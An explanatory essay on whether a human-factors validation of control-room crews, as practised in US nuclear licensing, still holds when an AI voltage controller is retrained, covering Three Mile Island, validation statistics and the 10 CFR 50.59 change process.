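# Can One Human-Factors Validation Cover a Controller That Keeps Being Retrained?

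## Why does retraining a controller raise a question about its operators?

Human-factors validation tests whether real operators can do their job safely with the real interface, procedures and automation. In nuclear power, this is done through integrated system validation (ISV), in which crews run realistic scenarios on a full simulator of their control room and evaluators judge them against criteria set beforehand. The crews work with a finished design, and the result holds as long as that design stays the same.

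Engineers are developing, and in a few places installing, software that learns from data how to run equipment on electricity grids and pipelines. Its owner can retrain it whenever new data comes in. Retraining can change what the software does even when the workstations of the operators who supervise it stay the same, so a test those operators passed with the old version may not count for the new one.

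### Three Mile Island and the control-room test

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, since the vessel was normally always full. They went by the level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and that level was high. So they cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressurizer from filling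 completely. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

The radioactive releases were small and had no detectable health effects, but the accident changed how regulators thought about operators. A study the NRC published in 1980 examined how far the design of the control room, the training and the emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. On this view, operator error has causes that a designer can find and remove before the plant runs. US rules that followed the accident require a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles", and the NRC carried that requirement into Part 53, its 2026 licensing rule for advanced reactors, as two NRC psychologists recount in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026).

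A checklist can confirm that a control room has an indicator for every important valve. Three Mile Island had an indication for the valve that stuck, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from it, combined with everything else they saw and had learned. Finding that kind of problem requires watching a crew at work. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, the manual its staff use to review a plant's human-factors programme, therefore defines ISV as performance-based tests of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support safe operation.

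The same manual also sets requirements for after the test. The plant as built must match the design that the crews tested, and its owner must monitor human performance so that the conclusions of the validation "remain valid with time". The NRC thus already treats the result as something that can go out of date. But the manual mostly covers changes that somebody designs and then installs, such as a new display or a replacement control system, and software that acquires its behaviour by training fits that category less well.

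### What an AI controller is and how it learns

A controller is software that sets valves, voltages, pumps or switches, or tells an operator how to set them. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule, such as switching in a particular device when the voltage at some point falls below a set value. In an AI controller, the rule is learned from data. Engineers call this learned rule a policy. It is a function $\pi$ that turns the measured state of the system at time $t$, $s_t$, into an action, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$.

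Power grid operators have to keep voltage close to its nominal value, typically within 5 percent either way, while demand and generation keep shifting. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a controller called Grid Mind to do this. They trained it on a simulated network with 14 nodes and five generators, using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The controller's input, called the state, consisted of the power flows on the lines and the voltages at the nodes. Each action set the target voltage of every generator at one of five levels between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal. The simulator then calculated the new voltages and returned a score, called the reward, which was higher when voltages came back into the normal range and when the controller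 needed fewer actions to get them there.

The controller was trained on 10,000 simulated grid conditions, with each load varying between 80 and 120 percent of its usual value. It needed two moves to clear the violations in the eighth condition, but only one to clear all six violations in the five-thousandth. Between those two points, the training process adjusted the numbers inside a neural network, without an engineer rewriting the rule. The values of those numbers when training stops determine the controller's policy.

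The reward shapes the policy as much as the data does. Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained a controller that switches capacitor banks, which support the voltage, and charges or discharges batteries. Its reward, apart from a separate penalty for breaking the voltage limits, is

$$r_t = -(w_1 L_t + w_2 S_t + w_3 D_t + w_4 B_t),$$

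where $L_t$ is the share of power lost in the lines, $S_t$ counts capacitor switchings, $D_t$ grows with heavy battery discharge, and $B_t$ measures how far the batteries end up from their desired charge. The $w$ terms are weights that the engineers choose. Suppose they raise $w_2$ to spare the switches and train again. The new policy will tend to leave the capacitors alone and lean on the batteries, so the same readings will now produce a different action. New data can have the same effect without anyone having chosen it. A season with more solar power teaches the controller about conditions it had hardly met, and the adjustment can spill over into conditions it already handled well.

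### Four cases after installation

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) divides a learning controller into two parts, a policy that selects actions and a learning algorithm that updates the policy. What happens to the learning algorithm once the controller is in service matters a great deal to the control-room operators.

The simplest arrangement is not to retrain the controller. Its policy is then fixed, and unless it is deliberately randomized, it takes the same action whenever it receives the same readings. The grid still changes, however. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests a frozen policy under greater uncertainty about demand than it met in training, to see whether better load estimates limit the loss of performance. Operators who have learned how a fixed policy behaves can still be surprised, but by changes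 in the grid rather than in the controller.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, as a risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight partner agencies. They advise owners to keep updating and refining their models with new operating data, and to validate them in simulation before deployment. This updating is retraining, which means producing a new version of a policy offline from new data and then installing it. A company that retrains every month or quarter knows the date of each change. It can compare the old and new versions before it commits, and postpone the installation if the crews are not ready.

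The company running the grid has less say when the change comes from a supplier. CISA notes that equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, and that some of those devices need an internet connection to work. A supplier may then install a new policy the company never asked for, on the supplier's own schedule and for reasons related to other customers. The agencies advise using contracts to require explicit details of every AI function, notice when the supplier finds that the AI can act wrongly, and operating-company control over switching features off. Without such terms, the crew on shift could be the first to notice an update.

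A controller that learns in service changes its policy while it controls the real system, so there are no separate releases to test before they go into use. Diao and colleagues intended Grid Mind to learn this way, receiving a reward after each action on the grid, updating its memory and continuing to improve. Such a controller may also need to explore, which means trying actions that its current policy does not favour. In one simulated test of an already trained Grid Mind, the researchers had reduced exploration almost to zero, but after one random action the controller still needed several more moves to correct the voltages. In their design, human operators check each proposed action before it takes effect, but this safeguard is only as reliable as the operators' sense of what a sound proposal looks like.

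Much of this work remains in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) describes practical deployment as still challenging, partly because a controller must cope with rare but critical failures. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a working grid control room, offers plans to operators, who keep full control.

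### What the operator has to know

An operator who supervises automation does little by hand for most of a shift, but must notice when the automation is failing or about to fail, and take over in time. This requires a mental model, which is a working idea of what the automation will do, when it will fail and when to step in. A wrong mental model does the most harm during a handover, when control passes from the automation to the operator or back. Similarly, CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because a problem can escalate before the operators become aware of it.

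Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains that an operator's mental model of a system directs attention to the information that matters and lets the operator combine scattered readings and project what will happen next. Good models of ordinary automation are already hard to form, because its logic is complex and mostly hidden. Machine learning systems have no distinct rules to read, and even their developers often cannot say which features of a situation the system relies on. Operators therefore build their models by watching what the system does, and often get them wrong. Endsley adds that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. They get little practice during long periods when the automation performs well.

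Operators learn slowly from experience how a controller behaves, and what they learn applies to the version that was running at the time. Endsley warns that if the AI's logic changes, users may not know that it has changed or be able to revise their mental models to fit.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment that tested a version of this. Participants worked with a classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, and over time learned the simple rule behind its mistakes, for example that it went wrong on blue squares. The researchers then installed a more accurate classifier. For some participants, the remaining errors fit the old pattern, for example only small blue squares, and the team of person and program did better. For others, the more accurate classifier also made errors of a new kind, and the team did worse than it would have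 without the update, because people had to learn a new pattern of mistakes. Classifying shapes is very different from running a grid, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the experiment shows that a team can perform worse even when its software becomes more accurate.

Better displays would help, but operators would still have to judge whether the controller's next move is sensible. Morrow and Hughes Green want screens that match operators' mental models and clearly show what an automated system is going to do. A voltage controller that displayed its next move would be easier to follow. However, an operator who judged that move by what the controller usually did last month could misjudge it even if the display was accurate.

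### Eight crews and a monthly update

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) reports that human operators primarily handled voltage control on transmission systems at the time. In this invented case, a company has given that work on a regional transmission grid to an AI controller, which makes and carries out a decision every 30 seconds. Eight control-room crews supervise it in equal shares, one crew at a time, and can switch to manual control whenever they see fit. The company retrains the controller's policy once a month.

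On these assumptions, the controller makes 2,880 decisions a day, or 86,400 in a 30-day month. Each crew is on duty for an eighth of that month, or 90 hours, and is present for 10,800 decisions, most of which will be uneventful. A crew gets only those 90 hours of direct experience with one version before the next replaces it.

Before the controller went live, all eight crews passed a human-factors validation with version 1. They learned how it behaves, including that when voltage sags on a winter evening, it doesn't act until the reading falls to 0.96 of nominal. A month later the company installs version 2, which acts at 0.98. This is an improvement by most measures, and the screens, alarms and written procedures stay the same. One evening a fault stops the controller from responding at all. Voltage is falling by 0.01 every five minutes, and the lower limit is 0.95. A crew that knew version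 2 would become suspicious at 0.98, 15 minutes before voltage reaches the limit. A crew that still expects version 1 notices nothing wrong until 0.96, when only five minutes are left. By then the controller has failed to act at about 20 decision points, and the crew has taken its inaction as normal each time.

Some of what the validation established does not depend on the controller's version. The crews could read the displays, work the manual controls and follow the procedures, and presumably they still can. But the evaluators also watched the crews decide when to trust the automation and when to take over, and those decisions concerned a policy that the first retraining replaced. This raises the question of what the original test still shows.

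## What does a nuclear control-room validation test, and how much does it prove?

The NRC's review manual, NUREG-0711, divides a plant's human-factors programme into twelve elements. The first six cover planning and analysis. The company applying for a licence or design approval sets up a human-factors team, studies the problems of similar plants and divides the plant's functions between people and automation. It then breaks the human share into tasks, works out how many operators it needs and identifies the human actions that matter most to safety. The next three elements cover the design of the interface, the procedures and the training. ISV is part of the tenth, verification and validation. The last two cover building the plant as designed and monitoring human performance once it runs.

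Before any crew enters the simulator, the applicant checks that the interface has every alarm, display and control that the task analysis calls for, and that these follow human-factors guidelines. Integrated system validation (ISV) comes after the applicant has resolved the significant problems found in both checks.

### How the test runs

Nobody can simulate every situation a plant might face, so the applicant tests a sample. The NRC expects the sample to include normal operation, failed instruments and displays, and accidents, some of them beyond what the plant was designed for. In some scenarios, people must monitor an automatic system that is important to risk or cope with a sudden increase in workload. The applicant should not favor textbook accidents or scenarios that it expects to go well.

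Three Mile Island shows why testing only familiar accidents is not enough. *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393), a 1997 report for the NRC by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, reproduces testimony from one of the plant's operators. He said that designers had planned the instruments around the accidents they anticipated, and that the emergency procedure he used to interpret the readings was based on the same accidents.

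Some scenarios should therefore take a crew beyond its written procedures. The NRC gives the example of a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets water from the reactor leak into the steam side of the plant. Radiation there would normally reveal the leak. If the radiation monitors have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes. The procedures still help the crew treat the symptoms, but the crew has to identify the leak by reasoning from its knowledge of how the plant works.

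The applicant writes a script for each scenario so that different crews face the same events. The script specifies the starting state of the plant, when each failure occurs and when the run ends. It also includes answers for the test staff to give when operators telephone someone outside the control room.

The participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, so they should be licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors, with a realistic spread of age and experience. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well. The evaluators must also have had no part in the design. Participants train much as the plant's own staff would, until their performance no longer changes significantly from one trial to the next, so the result describes crews that have finished learning the system.

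The simulator has to match the finished control room in appearance, layout, function and even ventilation noise. Its plant model must deliver each reading with the same delay as the real plant. The simulator must also include controls and displays that no scenario calls for, because they can affect how operators use the ones next to them.

During each run, the evaluators record what happens to the plant and whether the operators carry out the necessary tasks correctly and in time. They also measure workload and how well the operators understand the state of the plant, because plant data alone could hide a poor design. As O'Hara and Wachtel point out in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, skilled operators can often compensate for a poor design, but doing so has drawbacks such as high workload.

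The applicant sets a criterion for each measure beforehand and states whether that measure decides the result or only helps to explain it. Some criteria, such as the time available for an action, come from engineering analysis. Others come from the performance of existing plants or expert judgement.

When performance misses a criterion, the applicant records a human engineering discrepancy. It must resolve any discrepancy on a pass/fail measure before the design can be accepted. It assesses other discrepancies by their effect on safety, including the combined effect of several small ones, and may leave some uncorrected if it can justify doing so. Any correction changes the design that the crews tested. O'Hara and colleagues consider a limited, focused test sufficient when the problem was minor and its cause is clear, but otherwise recommend repeating the integrated system validation.

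### Why a simulator result should carry over to the plant

An applicant can't stage accidents at a real plant to see how the crew copes, so ISV always involves an inference from the simulator to the plant. O'Hara and colleagues make that inference depend on four kinds of validity:

- **System representation:** the tested plant model, interface, crews and scenarios represent the real ones.
- **Performance representation:** the measures and criteria capture the aspects of performance that matter to safety.
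- **Test design:** the way the evaluators run the test does not bias or blur the results.
- **Statistical conclusion:** the data support a prediction about future performance, allowing for chance.

A failure in any of these can mean approving a design that will not work in practice or rejecting one that would. Test design is a simple example. There are usually more scenarios than crews, and each crew runs only some of them. If a below-average crew got all the easy scenarios and an above-average crew got all the hard ones, every run might succeed, and the evaluators would not learn that weaker crews cannot handle the hard ones. Applicants therefore give each crew a similar range of scenarios and vary the order.

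Other biases are harder to remove. A crew in a simulator knows that something is likely to go wrong, and its decisions have no real consequences. In 1985, an operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and kept the plant shut for a long cleanup. O'Hara and colleagues cite the incident as a conflict between safety and production, and a simulator cannot fully reproduce that pressure.

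Retraining mainly threatens system representation. O'Hara and colleagues treat the plant model and the interface as constants because both respond to events according to well-defined characteristics that are the same in every scenario. The applicant therefore only has to reproduce them faithfully. Crews and events vary, and one crew's success is weak evidence about the next crew, however realistic the simulator is, so the applicant has to sample both along the dimensions likely to affect performance.

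This scheme has no separate category for automation, though the authors' diagram of the integrated system shows automatic controls acting on the plant alongside the operators. A simulator must reproduce those actions correctly to be a faithful copy of the plant, which implies that the automation belongs with the constants. That is a reasonable assumption for conventional controls. If a valve closes at a certain pressure in the simulator, the same logic will close it at that pressure in the plant until somebody makes a documented change.

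A policy retrained every month does not fit this assumption. Each version may be constant during its own test, but the automation varies over the life of the plant, as crews do, and the applicant has not sampled that variation. ISV scenarios include failed automation, but a controller that has stopped working poses a different problem from one that works properly and acts earlier than the tested version did. The applicant also could not sample versions as it samples crews, because future versions depend on data that nobody has collected yet.

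O'Hara and colleagues warn that a sample of operators can stop being representative after the test, for example because the qualifications required of operators have changed. Even a sound test then no longer describes the people at the controls. Retraining can likewise make the tested automation unrepresentative of the automation in use, and much faster than a workforce normally changes.

### What eight successful crews can show

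Even if the simulator, crews and scenarios represent the plant perfectly, chance can strongly affect the results of a test with few crews. The calculations below use invented test results to show how much.

Suppose that eight crews each run the same scenario once, and all eight pass. Let $p$ be the probability that another crew from the same population would fail it. If the crews perform independently, the chance of eight passes is $(1-p)^8$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

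$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31.$$

At the usual level of confidence, eight passes rule out only failure rates above 31 percent. The true rate may well be far lower, but these results cannot show it. If one crew in ten would fail the scenario, all eight crews would still pass 43 percent of the time. A single failure would raise the upper bound to 47 percent.

More runs lower the bound, but slowly. With 24 independent runs and no failures, it falls to about 12 percent. Reaching 5 percent takes 59 runs without a failure, and reaching 1 percent takes 299.

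An applicant could get 24 runs from eight crews by giving each crew three scenarios, but the runs would not be independent, since a strong crew tends to do well in all three. If the correlation between runs by the same crew were 0.5, the 24 runs would be equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 22 percent. That bound would apply only to the average over the three scenarios. Each scenario alone would still have only eight runs, with a bound of 31 percent.

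O'Hara and colleagues leave the number of crews to judgement rather than a formula, based on how alike the crews are and how strongly human performance affects the plant. They also have evaluators assume that performance is unacceptable unless the test shows otherwise. If evaluators assumed the opposite, a small, noisy test would favour the applicant, because it would rarely produce clear evidence of a problem.

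### Margins, judgement and earlier evidence

Counting passes discards much of what the evaluators observed. Suppose the eight crews had 20 minutes to complete an action and took 12 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If completion times follow a normal distribution, a standard calculation for eight observations adds 3.19 standard deviations to the average, giving 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of crews would finish within 18.4 minutes. The same eight runs then support a much stronger conclusion than the 31 percent bound from counting passes.

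The improvement depends heavily on the assumed distribution, though. A crew that misdiagnoses an accident may never take the right action, rather than taking it a few minutes late, and eight runs may not include such a crew.

The NRC raised a related point about Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. The company's *Response to Request For Additional Information (RAI)* reproduces the comment. The planned ISV would check that operators could complete the actions most important to risk within the time available. But the plan seemed to lack a step for recording how long they took and using those times to check the assumptions in the plant's human reliability analysis. With only a pass or a fail for each action, the analysts could not tell whether operators had finished with time to spare or only just in time.

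Even with full records, a rigorous statistical analysis is often not feasible. O'Hara and Wachtel explain that applicants spread their runs over many conditions, which leaves few runs under each. Crews also use different but equally acceptable strategies, so an average can be misleading. O'Hara and Wachtel recommend formal statistics where the data allow it. Where the data do not, evaluators compare the spread of the results with the criterion, judge whether the margin is wide enough, and document their reasons.

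The case for a design also rests on evidence from outside the test. O'Hara and colleagues argue that a design can only survive serious attempts to show that it fails, because logically nobody can truly validate it. They therefore want several kinds of evidence to agree, each with its own sources of error: the work of a qualified design team, task analysis, checks against guidelines, the ISV, tests of the finished plant and operating experience. The success of eight crews is more persuasive when the task analysis predicted it and similar plants have run well for years.

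The NRC inspected how Westinghouse had implemented its verification and validation programme for the AP1000 reactors planned at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and identified no violations. This finding adds to confidence in the test, but it is not an estimate of how often crews would fail in an accident.

Combining evidence in this way makes sense when samples are small, but all the evidence must be about the same design. The division of work between people and automation, the task analysis and the operator training all depend on assumptions about what the automation will do. If retraining the controller makes some of those assumptions false, the ISV and its supporting evidence both lose value.

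### One late test or several

Integrated system validation comes late because the crews need a finished design to test. By then the hardware, software, procedures and training exist, so a serious fault is expensive to correct. The corrected design may also differ from the one the crews tested.

The NRC audited the results of NuScale, a US developer of small reactors, partly to ensure that changes prompted by verification and validation did not undermine the ISV results. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Human Factors Engineering Integrated System Validation Plan* includes criteria for when to test again. The NRC also reviewed NuScale's scenarios and test plan before the ISV, so that the company could fix any problems with its method in time. Such a review makes a wasted test less likely, but it cannot show how crews will perform with the design.

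Multi-stage validation would gather evidence from several tests with operators, starting with partial simulators early in the design and ending with the complete control room. ISO 11064, an international standard on control centres, already recommends verification and validation throughout the design process. The NRC agrees that applicants should test throughout, but it counts the earlier tests as design work because they explore and settle design questions. It reserves the term "validation" for tests of whether the final design meets its requirements.

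Testing in stages lets the applicant find a confusing alarm or an unworkable division of tasks while it is still cheap to fix. More crews try the design in total, and the final test can concentrate on the situations in which earlier crews struggled.

Testing in stages also takes more resources. If the rule against reusing participants applied at every stage, each stage would need new operators, and few people may be qualified to operate a new type of reactor. Early tests on partial simulators can also miss important problems. O'Hara and colleagues accept partial interfaces for development tests but not for ISV, because a feature that a scenario does not use may still distract operators or slow their search for the right control.

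The hardest part is deciding how much an early result counts after the design changes. Suppose each of three stages uses eight new crews, and all 24 crews pass the same scenario. If nothing relevant changed between the stages, the applicant can pool the results and claim the 12 percent bound. If a change to the automation after the second stage altered what the crew must do, only the last eight runs count, and the bound returns to 31 percent.

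Most real cases would fall in between, and someone would have to judge which changes matter for which scenarios. With conventional software, they can start from a record of what the engineers changed and why. Retraining leaves no comparable record, so the owner would have to run the old and new versions through the same situations and compare their actions.

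## When does a change at a nuclear plant need a new human-factors review?

Owners of US nuclear plants regularly replace equipment, rewrite procedures and swap old instruments for digital ones. The NRC does not review most of this work in advance. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an owner make a change without NRC approval unless the change crosses certain thresholds. If it does, the owner must apply to amend the plant's licence, and the NRC reviewers may include human-factors specialists. Whether a retrained controller gets a human-factors review therefore depends first on how its owner classifies the retraining.

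### How the owner decides

The owner compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR), which describes the plant and the analyses showing that it is safe to run. Section 50.59 defines a change as a modification to the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling it, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it.

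The owner's engineers first screen the proposal under NEI 96-07, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. They judge whether the change could adversely affect a design function. If not, the owner records the reasons and goes ahead. If it could, the engineers evaluate the proposal against eight criteria. Four are met if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. The other four cover new types of accident, malfunctions with new results, design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the analysis methods in the final safety analysis report (FSAR). If the proposal meets any of the eight, the owner needs a licence amendment.

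Appendix D of the guideline covers digital modifications and includes a step for the operator interface. Engineers identify which of four general tasks the modification touches: monitoring the plant and detecting problems, assessing the situation, planning a response, and carrying it out. They then judge whether it makes any of those tasks harder, for example by increasing the chance of a mistaken operation or the time operators need to respond. If the added difficulty could harm a design function, the modification needs the full evaluation.

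This works well when a touch screen replaces a panel of switches and meters, because an engineer can compare the two side by side and look for problems. Retraining leaves the screen the same but changes how well the operators' expectations fit the controller, and drawings of the interface don't show that change.

### What leads to a review by NRC staff

NRC staff use the NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016) to assess the human-factors side of an application. They conduct a human-factors review if a modification is potentially significant to plant safety and affects personnel's roles, tasks, sequence of actions, timing or overall workload. A modification affects roles or tasks if it places new or different demands on people. The NRC's example is replacing automatic actions with manual ones.

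A change can meet this test without altering the screens. The NRC adds that even small modifications can have important effects on risk, especially when they affect an action that the FSAR credits, meaning one the safety case relies on operators to take. Reviewers look for important human actions in the plant's accident analyses, its risk assessment, and the analysis of how the plant would cope if its digital safety systems failed.

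Under NUREG-1764, the NRC's guide to reviewing changes in human actions, the staff use risk to set the level of review, so that the actions that matter most get the most detailed review. The NRC says the guide is particularly useful when the change in people's work results from something else, such as a plant modification, a new procedure or an equipment failure. Retraining the controller would be another example. The sooner an operator has to act, the more detailed the evaluation should be, but the NRC has set no time limit beyond which the staff can skip the evaluation.

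The review also covers interfaces that are not classed as safety-related. On an integrated digital control system, operators respond to events with the non-safety controls if those are available, and non-safety systems can distract them. If a voltage controller came under review, its owner could not exclude it just because it is not a safety system.

At an operating plant, the owner must complete ISV before putting the change into effect. In rare cases this is impossible, for instance because the simulator does not yet match the modified plant. The NRC may then base its approval on a smaller "preliminary" ISV and set a date for the full ISV in a licence condition.

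All of this is guidance for the staff rather than law, and an applicant can propose another way of meeting the regulations. It also applies only to changes that reach the staff.

### A monthly update at a nuclear plant

Suppose the voltage controller from the earlier example worked at a nuclear plant, where it kept the supply to the plant's own equipment above 0.95 of nominal voltage. The numbers here are invented. Below 0.95, conventional relays disconnect the plant from the grid and start its diesel generators. The crews passed their ISV with a version of the controller that acts when voltage falls to 0.98. This month the engineers retrained it with more weight on reducing switch wear, and the new version doesn't act until voltage falls to 0.96. The screens, alarms and procedures stay the same.

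Suppose the controller stops responding while voltage is falling by 0.01 every five minutes, as in the earlier example. The validated version would have given the crew 15 minutes' warning, but the new one gives them five. If the safety analysis allows the crew ten minutes to diagnose the failure and take manual control, the new version's warning is five minutes too short.

The owner could still treat this update as no change. The FSAR probably says only that an automatic controller keeps voltage within limits, which is true of both versions. The update replaces a file of numbers and adds no equipment. The engineers see no adverse effect on the design function, because in their tests the new version keeps voltage in range and the switches last longer. They also find nothing in the interface step in Appendix D, since the operators have the same displays and controls as before. The update would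 then be installed without anyone considering how it affects the crew.

There are good reasons for a rule that allows such updates. Plants routinely recalibrate instruments and adjust settings, and useful maintenance would stop if every adjustment needed an amendment. The relays protect the plant whatever the controller does. An owner who faced months of paperwork for each retraining would probably retrain less often, leaving crews with a controller that fitted the grid less and less well.

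But retraining produces new behaviour, whereas recalibrating an instrument restores the behaviour that the FSAR and the operators already assume. The definition of a change in 50.59 also includes the method of controlling a function, and the voltage at which a controller steps in is arguably part of that method. An engineer who compared the crew's 15 minutes and five minutes, rather than two identical screenshots, when applying Appendix D would have good reason to send the update to a full evaluation.

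The update would also meet part of the NRC's test for a human-factors review, because it changes the timing. It also changes the crew's workload. If voltage dips below 0.98 six times in a 12-hour shift but below 0.96 only once, and the crew spends three minutes checking each of the controller's actions, the new version cuts checking from 18 minutes a shift to three. The owner could fairly call that a benefit, but the crew now sees the controller act one-sixth as often and has fewer chances to learn how it behaves.

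It is less clear whether the update is potentially significant to safety. If the safety analysis credits the crew with taking over in ten minutes, the update clearly is. If the analysis relies on the relays alone, the owner can argue that a late takeover would cause little more than an unnecessary diesel start. That argument could be correct for a controller like this one, and the rules would then allow crews to work with automation that they had not validated.

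Gradual change is harder to catch than a single large step. If each of ten monthly updates lowered the threshold by 0.002, each would shorten the crew's warning by one minute, and the engineers could reasonably call each change negligible. Together they would shorten it by ten minutes. An owner who compared each version only with the previous month's might never notice, so each new version has to be compared with the one the crews validated.

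Suppose instead that the owner decided an update did need an amendment and a new ISV. If preparing, running and analysing the test took three months, an owner who retrains monthly would have trained three newer versions by the time the results arrived. A preliminary ISV would not help much, because it postpones the full test on the assumption that the design will stay the same until then, and the owner would already have replaced that version. The owner would also need the exception every month, though it is meant for rare cases.

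The NRC might not learn about updates that the owner handled alone until much later. Owners must send it summaries of their 50.59 evaluations at least every two years, and a controller retrained monthly could go through 24 versions in that time. Updates that passed the initial screening would normally not appear in the summaries. Inspectors can examine the screening records at the plant, but they would have little reason to look further if the design function was recorded as unchanged.

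### What regulators have said about AI that changes

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that many AI systems adapt to new data and change their behaviour in response to feedback, so "previous performance confirmation can quickly become obsolete". They were discussing evidence that the AI itself works, but the point applies at least as strongly to ISV, which confirms the performance of the AI and the crew together.

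Like Endsley, the regulators expect operators to find opaque AI harder to supervise than conventional circuits, whose logic reactor operators can memorise. Operators may distrust the AI and second-guess it, or trust it completely and stop checking. Since AI can change in use, the regulators advise owners to consider training programmes that they can adapt as it changes. They also want owners to work out how an operator would recognise the need to intervene, how control passes to the operator, and when and how it can return to the AI.

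According to the paper, owners may need to retrain a model to correct drift, but retraining can also introduce new biases or make the model fit its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. For AI that acts with considerable autonomy but could do little harm if it failed, the regulators still expect maintenance to be consistent with a predetermined process for controlling changes and notifying people of them. They also note that people may have less time to respond to a fault as autonomy increases.

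These principles are sensible, but the three regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. An owner who retrained a controller without adapting the crew's training would not break any rule by ignoring the paper.

The NRC also commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to examine whether its rules are ready for AI. The review covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts considered whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or roughly one in seven.

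The analysts sorted the gaps into eight categories. The largest concerns periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides assume that people do the work. Another covers training and human factors. The analysts found it unclear whether operators should train only on the controls they still operate, and whether AI systems should include switches for handing control to operators in special circumstances. The training question is crucial for a retrained controller because a programme limited to the manual controls would teach operators how to take over but not how to recognise when they should. None of the eight categories is specifically about AI that changes after the NRC approves it.

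The NRC summarises the result differently, saying that the current framework is generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. Both descriptions can be true, because most of the regulations require that something be done without specifying that a person must do it. This leaves room for AI but does not necessarily give a reviewer a way to judge it. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, a status update from the NRC's research office, acknowledges that without guidance both the applicant and the evaluator have difficulty assessing whether an application is complete. The working group preferred technical reports, interim guidance, a desk guide for staff or a single regulatory guide on AI. It ranked new rulemaking among the less desirable options, along with making no changes and relying on industry-wide AI standards. The 50.59 process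 will therefore probably not get a special provision for retraining soon.

Work on human factors for autonomous reactors is at an early stage. The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists RIL 2026-02, a May 1 report on autonomous operations for advanced reactors. It is groundwork for guidance, as its subtitle, "Topic Characterization and Technical Basis Needs Assessment", indicates. The NRC is further along with remote operation, where its April report, RIL 2026-01, includes recommendations for guidance. Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC surveyed designs ranging from highly automated to fully autonomous in *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, but left the question of whether existing guidance is adequate to possible later reports.

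Guidance on autonomy would help with some of the problems of retraining a controller, but not all. Morrow and Hughes Green argue that remote and autonomous operation call for procedures and training suited to supervision rather than manual control, and operators of a retrained controller need those too. But an autonomous reactor could run on fixed software for decades, so its crews would have to learn it only once.

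### The rules in late 2026

The law around these procedures is changing quickly. Part 53, the new licensing framework for advanced reactors, has been in force since spring 2026. It has its own provisions on human factors, staffing and training, and a subpart on maintaining and revising the information on which a licence rests (NRC response to public comments, 2026). *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), an NRC draft that accompanied the development of Part 53, would have the staff tailor each review to the plant, starting from a description of how people will operate it, including the roles of personnel and automation. That description would be a good place to record what a crew may assume about a learned controller, such as the voltage at which it acts, so that a later version that broke the assumption would count as a change.

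Owners of some newer plants have an alternative to the 50.59 criteria. In June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method, NEI 22-05, that evaluates changes by their effect on risk.

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the proposal would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. The NRC's text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, contains two changes to 50.59 relevant to retraining.

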